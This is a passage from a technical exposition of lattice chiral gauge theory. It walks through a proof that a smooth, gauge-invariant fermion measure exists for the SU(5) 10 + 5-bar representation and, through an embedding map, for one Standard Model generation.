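In some gauge fields, no choice of color axes brings every link close to the identity. On a periodic lattice, for example, the product of the links along a line that wraps around the lattice can be any matrix, even if every plaquette is the identity. Craig therefore compares the field with the free case separately in many small regions.

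In a box around a coarse point, one can carry the color axes at the center outward along straight lines. Because the field strength is weak, every link in the box is close to the identity in these axes. Craig gives each parent and all its children the same change of axes, so the copying matrix I_n does not change. For a box that extends L coarse steps from its center, H_{n,s} then differs from the free operator by at most C_loc ε(L + 1), where C_loc is another constant. This bound also includes the small difference between U and its smoothed version, which affects only the first comparison.

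To combine the boxes, Craig multiplies the fermion field ψ by overlapping weights, one centered on each coarse point and falling to zero L steps away. The squares of the weights add up to one everywhere, so the squared norms of the pieces add up to the squared norm of ψ. The free gap applies to each piece. There is an error, however, because H_{n,s} also connects neighboring blocks, where the weights differ slightly. Each of the eight directions in which it can do so contributes at most √3/L. Altogether,

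‖H_{n,s} ψ‖ ≥ [g_* − C_loc ε(L + 1) − 8√3/L] ‖ψ‖.

Larger boxes reduce the error 8√3/L but increase the error C_loc ε(L + 1). Craig first chooses L large enough that the first error is at most g_*/4, and then ε small enough that the second is too. Together the errors reduce the free gap g_* by at most half, so g = g_*/2. Since g_* is at most 1, L must be at least 56, and ε must be correspondingly small. The proof shows that a suitable ε exists but does not calculate it.

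This argument does not depend on the size of the lattice. If the periodic lattice is smaller than a box, one can lay many copies of it side by side. The error from the outer boundary becomes negligible as the number of copies grows, and the gap on the large array carries over to the single lattice.

The gap also prevents the number of positive eigenvalues of H_{n,s} from changing between s = 0 and s = 1, so the coarse and fine overlap operators D have the same index. This holds at every level, so refinement neither creates nor destroys instantons.

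### One term for each refinement

With the gap in place, the projector P_{n,s} = (1 + sign H_{n,s})/2 varies smoothly with both s and the original links. For fixed links it traces a path from the fine projector to the extended coarse one. The comparison term is the projector curvature added up over the strip between this path and the neighboring one that a small change η of the links produces:

B_{n,η} = i ∫₀¹ ds Tr{P_{n,s} [∂_s P_{n,s}, δ_η P_{n,s}]}.

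Lüscher's strip integral has the same form, with the size t of the potential in place of s. Unlike Lüscher's, the integral here doesn't depend on a choice of gauge, because rotating the original axes acts the same way on a parent and all its children.

The trace runs over the finer lattice of the pair, but η is a change of the original links. It alters the connection, the axes at the new points and hence both operators in the comparison. B_n is a real number that depends linearly on η, so its coefficients form a current on the original lattice. Craig's proposal for the full measure term is the sum

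𝔏 = B₀ + B₁ + B₂ + ...

When the original links go around a closed loop γ, the strips join into a cylinder. One rim of the cylinder is the loop of coarse projectors and the other the loop of fine ones. The curvature over the surface fixes the ratio of the return phases on the two rims:

exp(i ∮ B_n) = 𝒯_n/𝒯_{n+1}.

Here 𝒯_n is the return phase of the chiral projector at level n as the original links follow γ. The formula also holds when γ cannot shrink to a point within the admissible fields. The cylinder always exists, even if no disk spans γ, because its second direction is the interpolation parameter s.

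The same relation holds for two circles of latitude in the spin example. At each longitude, mixing the operators for the two latitudes moves the direction n along a meridian, and over a full circuit of longitude these paths cover the band between the circles. A circle that encloses the solid angle A has the return phase e^(−iA/2). This phase is −90 degrees for a coarse circle with A = π and −30 degrees for a fine one with A = π/3. The curvature over the band contributes the difference of −60 degrees.

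### Three levels written out

The first three comparisons involve four lattices, with spacings 1, 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27:

- exp(i ∮ B₀) = 𝒯₀/𝒯₁
- exp(i ∮ B₁) = 𝒯₁/𝒯₂
- exp(i ∮ B₂) = 𝒯₂/𝒯₃

In the product of the three, 𝒯₁ and 𝒯₂ each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel:

exp(i ∮ (B₀ + B₁ + B₂)) = 𝒯₀/𝒯₃.

In the spin example, let two more circles enclose solid angles of π/9 and π/27. The four return phases are then −90, −30, −10 and about −3.3 degrees. Comparing each circle with the next smaller one gives −60, −20 and about −6.7 degrees. These add up to about −86.7 degrees, which differs from the original −90 only by the phase of the smallest circle.

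The curvatures cancel in the same way. If Ω_n is the projector curvature at level n for given changes of the original links, then B_n has the curvature Ω_n − Ω_{n+1}, and three levels give

(Ω₀ − Ω₁) + (Ω₁ − Ω₂) + (Ω₂ − Ω₃) = Ω₀ − Ω₃.

These identities are exact for any number of levels. 𝒯₀ is the return phase 𝒯[γ] of the original projector, and integrability requires the measure current to reproduce it. The sum of the B_n therefore has the right phase around γ if the sum converges and the return phase on the finest lattice tends to one. Convergence depends on anomaly cancellation.

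## Why the sum converges and respects gauge invariance

The measure term is a sum over infinitely many refinements, and each comparison term B_n is a trace over a lattice with 81 times as many points as the one before. Each refinement also weakens the field, lowering the bound on a plaquette's distance from the identity by a factor of 9. If each point contributed in proportion to that distance, the bound on the total would grow by a factor of 81/9 = 9 per refinement. If it contributed in proportion to the square of the distance, the bound would stay the same. This kind of estimate can therefore prove convergence only if the contributions start at a higher power. Craig proves that for the 10 + 5-bar they start at the fourth power, so the bound shrinks by a factor of 9⁴/81 = 81 per refinement.

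The number of points enters this count only once, when the trace sums over them. Changing one original link alters every sampled link in a fixed neighborhood, and each refinement adds more sampled links there. But the norm of the resulting change in H, the largest factor by which it can stretch a fermion field, depends on the largest change at any one point, not on how many points change. For example, a diagonal matrix with a million entries of 0.1 has norm 0.1, although its trace is 100,000.

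### Short paths and long paths

B_n contains the projector (1 + sign H)/2, where H now stands for the interpolated operator H_{n,s}. Like Hernández and colleagues, Craig expands sign H in polynomials, though in a different series. The norm of H is at most 13, because the four derivative terms contribute at most 1 each, the four cosine terms at most 2 each, and the subtracted constant 1. For a number Λ slightly above 13, let Z = 1 − H²/Λ². Then

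sign H = (H/Λ)(1 + Z/2 + 3Z²/8 + 5Z³/16 + ...).

If H has the gap g, the eigenvalues of Z lie between 0 and 1 − g²/Λ². The terms therefore shrink exponentially, at a rate that is the same for every level, every admissible field and every lattice size. The guaranteed rate is very slow, but an existence proof needs only some fixed rate. The proven gap is at most 1/2, so the bound on each power of Z is at most about 0.15 percent smaller than the bound on the previous one.

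The term with Zᵐ applies H at most 2m + 1 times, and each application moves a fermion by at most one step. For B_n, a step goes from one block of 81 fine points to a neighboring block, a distance of h = 3⁻ⁿ. The trace contains three projectors, so a product of one term from each, with total order M, involves closed paths of at most 2M + 3 steps. The product's size is at most a power of M + 1 times qᴹ, for a fixed q below 1, so the contribution of long paths is exponentially small.

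### The color-trace identity

B_n contains the trace, over the fifteen fields, of the product of the color matrices along a closed path. Near the identity, each matrix can be expanded in generators, the basic rotations of SU(5), so the next step is to determine which traces of generators contribute.

Let R be the 10 + 5-bar and R* its conjugate, in which all charges are reversed. A generator in R* is minus the transpose of the same generator in R. Transposing a product reverses its order, so the trace of b generators in R* equals (−1)ᵇ times the trace of the reversed product in R. For generators T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄ in R, this has the following consequences:

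- With no generators, the trace is 15 in both representations.
- With one generator, it is zero in both.
- With two, the traces agree because tr(T₂T₁) = tr(T₁T₂).
- With three, they differ by tr(T₁T₂T₃ + T₃T₂T₁) = tr(T₁(T₂T₃ + T₃T₂)). This vanishes exactly when the cubic gauge anomaly cancels, and for a single charge it reduces to twice the sum of e³.
- With four, they differ by ½ tr([T₁, T₂](T₃T₄ + T₄T₃) + [T₃, T₄](T₁T₂ + T₂T₁)). The commutator of two generators is again a generator, so both parts vanish by the cubic condition.

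With five generators, the traces can differ. Writing χ_R(g) for the trace of the group element g in the representation R, Craig uses the identity

χ_R(g) − χ_R*(g) = det(1 − g),

where g on the right is the original 5 × 5 matrix. Expanding the determinant gives the alternating sum of the traces of g on antisymmetric products of zero to five color vectors. Labeled by their dimensions, these are 1 − 5 + 10 − 10-bar + 5-bar − 1. The ones cancel, and the rest is the difference between the 10 + 5-bar and its conjugate. For a rotation by a small angle t, each of the five eigenvalues of 1 − g is at most proportional to t, so the determinant is at most of order t⁵.

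Hypercharge gives a numerical example. The sums of y and y³ over one generation are zero, but the sum of y⁵ is

−3,072 + 6 + 7,776 + 96 − 486 = 4,320.

A hypercharge rotation by a small angle θ therefore changes the trace by 2i · 4,320 θ⁵/120 = 72iθ⁵ more in R than in R*. The determinant gives the same number, because the five color components have hypercharges −2, −2, −2, 3 and 3, whose product is −72.

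Each contribution to B_n is the real part of i times a trace. Replacing R by R* turns every color matrix into its complex conjugate, and a fixed change of spin axes does the same to the gamma matrices. The whole trace then becomes its complex conjugate, so the contribution changes sign. But a term with at most four generators is the same for R and R*, so it must be zero.

The 10 and the 5-bar have nonzero cubic traces that are equal and opposite, so an estimate that bounded the two multiplets separately would lose the cancellation. In a vectorlike theory, R and R* are equivalent, so terms with any number of generators vanish. The measure current is then zero, which is consistent with such theories needing no special choice of phase.

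Lüscher used the same cancellation in perturbation theory. Craig applies it to whole contributions at fixed lattice spacing, not only to the first terms of an expansion.

### Counting powers of the spacing

The factors of h come from a suitable choice of color axes. Starting at one point of the closed path, Craig carries the axes outward along straight lines. In these axes the gauge potential is zero at the starting point and grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. For example, a uniform magnetic field F has the potential Fr/2 at distance r. A short path has steps of length about h and stays within about h(M + 1) of the starting point. Adding up the potential along one step therefore gives at most a constant times h²(M + 1).

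To find how many such factors each contribution contains, Craig multiplies the potential in a small patch around the path by a number u between 0 and 1. Let f(u) be the resulting contribution to B_n. The change of the original link, which defines the current, already supplies one generator. This generator need not be small. Every derivative with respect to u supplies at most one more generator, along with a factor h²(M + 1). The derivative with respect to the interpolation parameter s changes only numerical coefficients and supplies none. Since terms with at most four generators vanish, f and its first three derivatives are zero at u = 0. Taylor's theorem then gives

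f(1) = (1/6) ∫₀¹ (1 − u)³ f⁗(u) du,

where f⁗ is the fourth derivative. It contains four factors of h², so the contribution at one starting point is at most a constant times h⁸, apart from powers of M + 1 that the exponential qᴹ outweighs. There are h⁻⁴ possible starting blocks per unit of original volume. Altogether,

h⁸ · h⁻⁴ = h⁴.

The bounds on B₁, B₂ and B₃ are therefore the same constant times 1/81, 1/6,561 and 1/531,441. The bounds from B₁ onward sum to 1/80 of that constant. B₀ does not have this small factor, because its coarse links are the original U and not a sample of the smooth connection. But B₀ occurs only once, so a finite bound on it is enough.

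Multiplying the potential by u resembles the shrinking that failed for nonabelian fields in Lüscher's approach. Here the scaling applies only inside a patch where the chosen axes keep the potential small, so the links stay close to the identity and the gap stays open for every u. The scaling is used only to estimate one contribution, so it does not change the actual field U or require a path of admissible fields across the whole lattice.

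Some paths, including those that wind around the periodic lattice, are too long to fit into a patch. For these, h(M + 1) is at least some fixed number c, so [h(M + 1)/c]⁸ is at least one. Multiplying their bound by this factor therefore keeps it valid and produces the same h⁸. It also adds eight powers of M + 1, which the exponential again outweighs.

None of this assumes weak coupling. The coupling appears in the weight e^(−S(U)), while B_n depends only on the links. Taylor's formula is exact and includes all higher powers of the field. The small number in the proof is the spacing of the auxiliary lattices, which has no physical meaning.

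### The count with an anomaly

The proof needs similar bounds for the projector curvature Ω_n, which determines the phases around small loops, and for the total gauge anomaly on the lattice at level n. The curvature involves two changes of the links, which supply two generators, so only three more factors have to come from the field to reach five. The anomaly involves one rotation of the axes, which supplies one generator, so four have to come from the field.

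If the cubic anomaly did not cancel, terms with three generators would already contribute. B_n would then have only two factors of h², and the sum over starting points would cancel both.

| Quantity | Size per starting point | Bound on the total | Bound if the cubic anomaly did not cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison term B_n | h⁸ | h⁴ | constant |
| Projector curvature Ω_n | h⁶ | h² | h⁻² |
| Total gauge anomaly | h⁸ | h⁴ | constant |

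In an anomalous theory, the bound on B_n would therefore stop shrinking, and the bound on the curvature would grow by a factor of 9 at every step. These bounds would no longer show that the sum converges, though they would not prove that it diverges.

### Why distant links have little influence

Path length also determines how strongly distant links affect the current. A term of order M depends only on original links within a distance R + Ch(M + 1), where R and C are fixed numbers. R covers the neighborhood from which the smooth connection and its color axes are built. A link at a distance d much greater than R can therefore affect only terms with M at least about d/(Ch), and the factor qᴹ makes its influence exponentially small in d. The same distance takes more steps on a finer lattice, so the influence decays faster.

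The current's derivatives obey the same kind of bound. Each additional link derivative multiplies a term by further powers of M + 1, because it can act in more than one place. Craig uses part of the exponential decay to bound the dependence on distance and the rest to control these powers. The constants in the bounds grow with the number of derivatives, but one decay rate λ works for all of them, so the current is smooth as well as local. Lüscher's interpretation of the measure term as a local counterterm, a correction that acts like an extra piece of the action, depends on such bounds.

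A local term must be computable from nearby links alone, whether or not those links extend to an admissible field on the whole lattice. Bounding the term therefore requires a gap for part of an operator, but cutting a block out of a matrix can destroy its gap. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) has eigenvalues +1 and −1, but its upper left entry, which belongs to the first point alone, is zero. To avoid this, Craig restricts the input to the region but keeps all of the output. In the example, the matrix takes a field at the first point to a field of the same size at the second, so counting that output preserves the gap. The squares of H in the polynomials then also include paths that leave the region and return.

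Unlike the bounds in Lüscher's abelian proof, these hold on periodic lattices of any size, even with only one or two points in some direction. The current still differs from its infinite-lattice counterpart, but the difference shrinks exponentially as the shortest period grows.

### Matching the phases around small loops

Adding the first N comparisons gives a measure term with curvature Ω₀ − Ω_N. The remainder Ω_N is at most a constant times 9⁻ᴺ, so it tends to zero. The derivatives of the sum also converge, so Craig can differentiate it term by term. The full measure term therefore has the curvature Ω₀ of the original chiral projector. This property, called differential integrability, ensures that the measure is consistent around every loop that can shrink to a point.

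### Rotating and reflecting the axes

Gauge covariance follows from how the finer lattices inherit their color axes. A parent and its children rotate together, so rotating the original axes applies the same change of basis to every operator in B_n. This leaves the trace unchanged, so the current rotates with the axes, as gauge covariance requires.

Reflections of the lattice instead reverse the sign of every B_n. They turn γ5 into −γ5, and hence H into −H up to a change of basis, so the projector P becomes 1 − P. In the trace of P[∂_sP, δ_ηP], the signs from the two derivatives cancel, but replacing the P in front of the commutator with 1 − P reverses the sign of the trace, because the trace of a commutator is zero. Reflecting one coordinate preserves the sign of the current's component along that direction and reverses the signs of the other three, apart from the color rotation needed to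 compare the two ends of a reversed link.

### The divergence equation

Covariance does not guarantee that the current has the right divergence. To prove this, Craig evaluates the measure term for a change of the links that is itself a small gauge transformation, with angles ω(x). Every fine point receives the value of ω at its original ancestor. Let G_n be the matrix that applies this rotation to the fermions at level n, and define

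m_n = i Tr{(P̂₋[U⁽ⁿ⁾] − P₊) G_n}.

At level 0, this is the lattice gauge anomaly multiplied by the angles and added up over all points, Σ ω^a(x) 𝒜^a(x).

A gauge transformation changes the interpolated projector P by the commutator [G, P], where G = G_{n+1} acts on the finer lattice. Inserting this into the comparison term gives

B_n = i ∫₀¹ ds Tr{P [∂_sP, [G, P]]} = i ∫₀¹ ds Tr(G ∂_sP).

The second step uses P(∂_sP) + (∂_sP)P = ∂_sP, which follows from differentiating P² = P. Since G does not depend on s, the integral is simply the difference between Tr(GP) at the coarse and fine ends, times i. Subtracting Tr(GP₊) from both ends does not change this difference. It also removes the states added to the coarse lattice, on which the projector equals P₊. The result is

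B_n = m_n − m_{n+1}.

The spin example shows the same cancellation if a rotation about the vertical axis stands in for the gauge transformation. With the north pole as the reference, m is (cos θ − 1)/2 per unit of longitude. For the four circles with solid angles π, π/3, π/9 and π/27, this gives −1/4, −1/12, −1/36 and −1/108. The three comparisons between successive circles are therefore −1/6, −1/18 and −1/54. If the sequence continues indefinitely, the comparisons add up to −1/4, the value of the measure term found earlier for the first circle.

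For the lattice theory, the first N comparisons add up to m₀ − m_N. The remainder m_N is at most a constant times 81⁻ᴺ for any fixed field, lattice and choice of angles. The copied angles can jump between neighboring fine points with different ancestors, but this does no harm because the bound depends only on the largest angle. In the limit, the measure term for a gauge transformation equals m₀. Since the angles at different points are arbitrary, this gives

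(∇*·j)^a(x) = 𝒜^a(x)

at every point and for every component.

Lüscher's abelian proof relied on a list of all possible forms of the anomaly. Craig's argument does not need such a list, because refinement directly produces a current with the required divergence.

This last step still requires anomaly cancellation. Without it, m_N would generally approach the continuum anomaly of the smooth connection instead of zero. Even if the sum converged, the divergence of the current would then differ from the lattice anomaly by this continuum anomaly, and the fermion integral would not be gauge-invariant.

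## Closed loops of gauge fields and the finished measure

The measure current now has the right curvature and divergence. Its phase W therefore equals the return phase 𝒯 of the chiral projector around every loop of admissible fields that can shrink to a point. For other loops, the two phases can still differ by a constant factor, such as −1. This difference does not matter in perturbation theory, where all fields stay close to the trivial one and Lüscher needed only the curvature condition to guarantee a measure. A measure for all admissible fields must also have W = 𝒯 on the loops that cannot shrink.

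### A sign that no current can remove

The SU(2) anomaly Witten discovered in 1982 is such a leftover sign. It occurs in a theory with one left-handed doublet and no cubic anomaly. A doublet is equivalent to its conjugate, so a doublet of Dirac fermions, which have both handednesses, amounts to two left-handed doublets. The fermion integral for a single left-handed doublet is therefore the square root of a Dirac determinant. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Dirac operator come in pairs iλ and −iλ, and the square root is the product of one λ from each pair.

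SU(2) gauge transformations g(x) in four dimensions fall into two classes, and those in the second class cannot be continuously deformed into the identity. Witten followed the eigenvalues along a path of gauge fields from A to its transform A^g, with g in the second class. The spectrum is the same at both ends of the path, because A and A^g describe the same physical field. But an odd number of the chosen eigenvalues pass through zero along the path and change places with their partners, so the product of the chosen eigenvalues changes sign. The contributions of A and A^g to the path integral then cancel, so the normalization Z is zero and every prediction takes the form 0/0.

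In *On Witten's global anomaly for higher SU(2) representations*, Bär numerically followed the eigenvalues of the overlap operator along such a path. An odd number of eigenvalue pairs change places for the representations with two and six components, and an even number for the representation with four, as Witten had predicted.

On a lattice, g consists of a separate SU(2) matrix at each point, and each matrix can change continuously into the identity, so the path can be closed. It goes from U to U^g through physically different fields, which are admissible if the lattice is fine enough, then returns to U through gauge transforms of U, whose plaquettes stay as close to the identity as those of U. The fermion integral changes sign on the way to U^g, but gauge invariance requires it to stay constant on the way back.

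A zero current satisfies every local condition in this theory because the lattice anomaly and the projector curvature are both zero. Both change sign when the charges are conjugated, and a doublet is its own conjugate. The zero current gives W = 1 for every loop, but 𝒯 = −1 for this loop. *Global Anomalies in Chiral Gauge Theories on the Lattice* identifies this obstruction to a fermion measure with Witten's anomaly. Refining the lattice does not remove the obstruction. The comparison terms B_n vanish for the same reason as the curvature, so the return phase is −1 on every finer lattice, however close its plaquettes are to the identity.

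In continuous spacetime, topology determines which theories have this problem. A loop of gauge fields in four dimensions forms a single gauge field in five. Witten explains that if the ordinary anomalies cancel, the leftover phase is one whenever the five-dimensional space and its field are the boundary of a six-dimensional space with a field. For SU(2), some are not boundaries, such as a four-sphere with one instanton multiplied by a circle around which the fermions are periodic. Liu (2026) notes in *Matching lattice and continuum chiral determinants at finite volume* that SU(5) has no such exceptions, so the continuum theory with the 10 + 5-bar has no global anomaly. Craig proves the corresponding statement on the lattice without using this classification.

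### Moving the problem to the finest lattice

Let γ be a closed loop of admissible fields, and let γ_h be the corresponding loop on the auxiliary lattice with spacing h = 3⁻ⁿ. The comparison terms have a convergent sum in which all the intermediate return phases cancel. Full integrability, W[γ] = 𝒯[γ], therefore holds exactly when 𝒯[γ_h] tends to one.

Craig proves this by connecting γ_h to a second loop of fields, whose return phase must be one by symmetry. The two loops bound a cylinder, and the phase difference between them vanishes as h goes to zero.

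### Two color vectors that vanish nowhere

For every field U_t on the loop, the smooth connection used for refinement comes with a five-dimensional color space at each point of spacetime. Together these spaces form a vector bundle, a family of vector spaces that varies smoothly over a base. The base here is five-dimensional, the spacetime torus times the circle that t runs around. The bundle can be twisted, like a Möbius strip, so five color axes that vary smoothly over the whole base may not exist.

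Two such axes always exist, however. A smooth choice of one color vector at each point has five complex components, so it vanishes only where ten real equations hold at once. The base has only five coordinates, so a typical choice vanishes nowhere. By contrast, the wind on a globe has two components and depends on two coordinates, so it can vanish at isolated points, and on a sphere it must vanish somewhere.

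Scaling the color vector to length one gives the first axis. The vectors orthogonal to it have four complex components, giving eight equations for five coordinates, so a second axis also exists.

Craig then chooses a new connection that keeps these two axes fixed and rotates the three remaining color directions by matrices in SU(3). This SU(3) is used only in the proof and need not be the SU(3) of the strong force.

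Under the auxiliary SU(3), the five colors split into a triplet and two singlets. The 10 consists of antisymmetric pairs of colors:

- Two colors from the triplet form an antitriplet.
- One color from the triplet and either of the singlets form a triplet, so there are two of these.
- The two singlets together form one singlet.

The 5-bar contributes another antitriplet and two singlets. Altogether,

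10 + 5-bar → 2(3) + 2(3-bar) + 3(1),

which has 6 + 6 + 3 = 15 components, as it should. Every triplet now has an antitriplet as its partner, so the fermions are vectorlike under the auxiliary SU(3), although they are chiral under SU(5).

### Why the return phase is exactly one

Complex conjugation turns a triplet into an antitriplet. Combining it with an exchange of the partners gives a map of the fifteen color components that is compatible with the auxiliary connection and is its own inverse.

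The spin components have their own conjugation, which is compatible with the gamma matrices. On two components of the same handedness, it maps (a, b) to (−b*, a*), up to a sign. Applying it twice gives (−a, −b). The combined map J, which conjugates both color and spin, therefore satisfies J² = −1.

Let Q be the unitary matrix by which transport around the auxiliary loop rotates the left-handed fields. It commutes with J. If v is an eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue λ, then

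Q(Jv) = J(Qv) = J(λv) = λ* Jv,

because J conjugates numbers. So Jv is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ*.

The vectors v and Jv are also orthogonal. J reverses the order of inner products, (Ja, Jb) = (b, a), so (Jv, J²v) = (Jv, v). Since J² = −1, the left side equals −(Jv, v), so (Jv, v) is zero. The eigenvalues of Q therefore come in pairs λ and λ*, the product of each pair is 1, and the determinant of Q is 1.

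This argument also fixes the sign of the determinant, because with J² = −1 the eigenvalue −1 always occurs an even number of times. If J² were +1, Jv could equal v, and a single eigenvalue −1 would make the determinant −1.

A single SU(2) doublet lacks this protection. Its color and spin conjugations both square to −1, so the combined map squares to +1. *Witten's SU(2) anomaly on the lattice* points out that there is therefore a basis in which H is real for all link configurations. The return matrix is also real in that basis, and a real orthogonal matrix can have determinant −1.

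Craig modifies the transport along the auxiliary loop by including the auxiliary color rotation for both the fermion and the antifermion fields. The color axes on the fine lattice come from the original connection, and the auxiliary connection rotates relative to them as t increases. Ordinary projector transport compares only numerical components in these axes, so it would not preserve the pairing. With the rotation included, the same pairing applies to both fields, and the two return determinants equal one.

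### Two corrections that vanish

To recover the phase of γ_h, Craig has to remove the added color rotation and replace the auxiliary connection with the original one. The replacement uses a straight line of connections from the original at r = 0 to the auxiliary one at r = 1. The parameter t runs around the loop, so r and t together parametrize the cylinder.

The fields in the middle of the cylinder may be strong, which stopped the shrinking method for nonabelian groups. Here they only need to be admissible on sufficiently fine lattices. For example, if their field strength reaches 100 in units of the original spacing, a plaquette on the lattice with spacing 1/81 differs from the identity by about 100/81² ≈ 0.015, which is below the upper bound of 1/60 required for the gap.

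The exact result is

𝒯[γ_h] = exp(−i ∫ κ_h dr dt − i ∫ m_h dt).

The first integral adds up the projector curvature κ_h over the cylinder. The second integral removes the color rotation. m_h has the same form as the total gauge anomaly, with the rotation along the loop in place of a gauge transformation.

The color-trace identity that made the current converge also bounds these two corrections. Counting generators as before shows that |κ_h| is at most a constant times h² and |m_h| is at most a constant times h⁴. Each refinement reduces these bounds by factors of 9 and 81, respectively. If both bounds were one radian on some lattice, four refinements later they would be 1/6,561 and about 1/43,000,000 of a radian.

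Both corrections therefore vanish in the limit, 𝒯[γ_h] tends to one, and W[γ] = 𝒯[γ]. The constants in the bounds depend on the loop and on the auxiliary connection chosen for it. This dependence is acceptable because integrability is a separate equation for each loop.

The proof also doesn't require a list of the loops that cannot shrink. Lüscher's abelian proof relied on such a list, and none is available for the admissible fields of SU(5).

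### Assembling the measure

Lüscher's reconstruction now gives the measure, and Craig uses it to give an explicit formula for the phase factor e^(iφ(U)). Projector transport carries the basis chosen at a reference field U₀ along a path to the field U. Expressing the transported vectors in the basis chosen at U gives an N × N matrix, whose determinant is a phase. The factor e^(iφ(U)) is the product of this determinant, the phase chosen at U₀, and W⁻¹ for the path.

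The spin example shows why the path does not matter. On the circle at 60 degrees from the pole, let the reference point be at longitude 0 and the target at longitude 180 degrees. Transport east gives v multiplied by a phase of −45 degrees, and transport west gives v multiplied by one of +45 degrees. The measure term is −1/4 per unit of longitude, so W also has a phase of −45 degrees for the eastern path and +45 degrees for the western one. Dividing by W therefore gives v in both cases.

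Full integrability likewise ensures that any two paths give the same lattice measure. The measure is also smooth, because nearby fields have nearby paths.

Gauge invariance follows from the divergence equation. When the links change by a small gauge transformation, this equation makes the corrected transport agree with the corresponding rotation of the fermion fields. On the lattice with ten points in each direction, a gauge transformation is a list of 10,000 SU(5) matrices, each of which can be deformed continuously to the identity. Every gauge transformation is therefore a series of small ones, so the invariance extends to all of them, including those that cannot be deformed to the identity in continuous spacetime.

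The measure could acquire a phase even under gauge transformations that leave U unchanged. For example, if all links equal the identity, applying the same rotation at every point doesn't change them. Building up such a transformation gradually takes the links around a closed loop, and full integrability ensures that the resulting phase is one.

### Fields with zero modes

Zero modes cause no difficulty because the construction never uses D⁻¹. The current and the transport depend only on the chiral projector, which is smooth as long as H has a gap. The measure therefore exists even where M, the matrix of D between the fermion and antifermion bases, has zero determinant or is not square.

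The phase still matters in these cases. Suppose M is a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 0 and m. Its determinant is zero, so the fermion integral is zero when nothing is inserted. If the measured quantity contains the zero mode's factors c₁ and c̄₁, the integral over the other two coefficients gives m. With the phase included, the result is m e^(iφ(U)), up to a sign from the ordering of the Grassmann variables.

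In the field of one SU(5) instanton, the fermion and antifermion spaces differ by four dimensions, three from the 10 and one from the 5-bar. The fermion integral then vanishes unless the measured quantity contains at least four additional fermion fields.

### The phases that remain free

The phase chosen at U₀ remains free in each connected region, and only the relative phases of different regions affect predictions. Cluster decomposition, the independence of distant experiments, can reduce this freedom to the θ angle. Suppose that the fields with instanton number k form one region, with the constant c_k, and set c₀ = 1. If k instantons are far away from l others, their contributions should multiply, so

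c_{k+l} = c_k c_l.

This gives c_k = e^(iθk), with a single free angle θ.

Witten accepts this argument on a torus for groups such as SU(5), but notes that it fails for some others. For SU(N)/Z_N, in which rotations that differ by an Nth root of unity are treated as the same, the instanton number on a torus can be a fraction. The fractional part does not belong to a localized object, so it cannot be moved to a distant place as the argument requires. Some groups also have discrete θ angles, which take only finitely many values and which cluster decomposition does not seem to fix either.

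The current is not unique. Liu points out that multiplying the fermion integral by e^(if(U)), where f is a gauge-invariant function of the links, leaves the phase around every closed loop unchanged but changes the relative phase of two fields. If f is local, this is equivalent to adding a term to the force field's action. In perturbation theory, Lüscher found that the measure is unique up to local terms of this kind, which are irrelevant in the continuum limit.

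## From SU(5) to the Standard Model and other theories

The finished measure belongs to a theory whose links are SU(5) matrices, with 24 real parameters each. A Standard Model link has only twelve. It consists of a matrix g₃ in SU(3) for the strong force, a matrix g₂ in SU(2) for the weak force, and a complex number z of size one for hypercharge, with 8 + 3 + 1 parameters. Craig combines the three into one SU(5) matrix:

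φ(g₃, g₂, z) = diag(z⁻² g₃, z³ g₂).

This matrix is block diagonal, with a 3 × 3 block and a 2 × 2 block. Its determinant is (z⁻²)³(z³)² = 1, as required for SU(5). The measure for a Standard Model configuration U is the SU(5) measure evaluated at φ(U), the configuration obtained by replacing each link (g₃, g₂, z) of U with φ(g₃, g₂, z).

The map gives every fermion its correct charges. Of the five SU(5) colors, three form a color triplet with y = −2 and two form a weak doublet with y = 3. The 5-bar has the opposite charges, so it contains the down antiquark with y = 2 and the neutrino-electron pair with y = −3. The 10 consists of antisymmetric pairs of colors, whose hypercharges add. Two colors from the triplet give the up antiquark (−2 − 2 = −4), one from the triplet and one from the doublet give the quark pair (−2 + 3 = 1), and the two from the doublet give the positron (3 + 3 = 6).

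The Dirac operator and chiral projector of one generation in the field U are therefore the same matrices, up to a fixed relabeling, as those of the 10 + 5-bar in the field φ(U). The properties of the measure also carry over. The map φ acts on each link separately, so the current stays smooth and local. φ also maps Standard Model gauge transformations to SU(5) gauge transformations, and closed loops of fields to closed loops.

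Anomaly cancellation also carries over, including the mixed conditions that involve two forces. For hypercharge and the weak force, the hypercharges of all doublets must add up to zero, and they do: 3(1) + (−3) = 0. For hypercharge and the strong force, the hypercharges of all triplets and antitriplets also add up to zero: 2(1) − 4 + 2 = 0.

### No grand unification

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed SU(5) as an actual symmetry of nature. Their grand unified theory has twelve additional gauge particles, which turn quarks into leptons and make the proton unstable. Craig's lattice theory has no such particles, because the path integral runs only over the twelve parameters of each Standard Model link. In *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions*, Hsu (2026) uses the same map and also stresses that it adds no grand-unified gauge bosons.

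Craig's theory doesn't require the three forces to have the same strength either. The action S(U) needs only the gauge invariance of the Standard Model, so it can contain three unrelated couplings. More general SU(5) fields appear in the proof that the phases around closed loops agree, but not in the path integral.

### Four possible gauge groups

The Standard Model's gauge group is not completely known. Consider the element

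c = (e^(2πi/3), −1, e^(πi/3)),

where the first two entries stand for multiples of the identity matrices in SU(3) and SU(2). Here z = e^(πi/3), so z⁻² = e^(−2πi/3) and z³ = −1. The two blocks of φ(c) are therefore

e^(−2πi/3) · e^(2πi/3) = 1 and (−1) · (−1) = 1.

So φ maps c to the identity, and c has no effect on any of the fermions. The sixth power of c is the identity, and the powers of c form the group Z₆.

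Since c acts on the known fields exactly as the identity does, the two may be the same element of the true gauge group. Treating some powers of c as the identity is called taking a quotient. There are four possibilities, G_q = [SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1)]/Z_q with q = 1, 2, 3 or 6. They allow different electric charges for particles without color:

| q | Powers of c that equal the identity | Allowed electric charges of colorless particles |
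|---|---|---|
| 1 | only c⁶ | multiples of 1/6 |
| 2 | c³ and c⁶ | multiples of 1/3 |
| 3 | c², c⁴ and c⁶ | multiples of 1/2 |
| 6 | all | integers |

For example, c multiplies a particle with no color and no weak charge by e^(πiy/3). If c equals the identity, this factor must be one, so y is a multiple of 6 and the electric charge y/6 is an integer.

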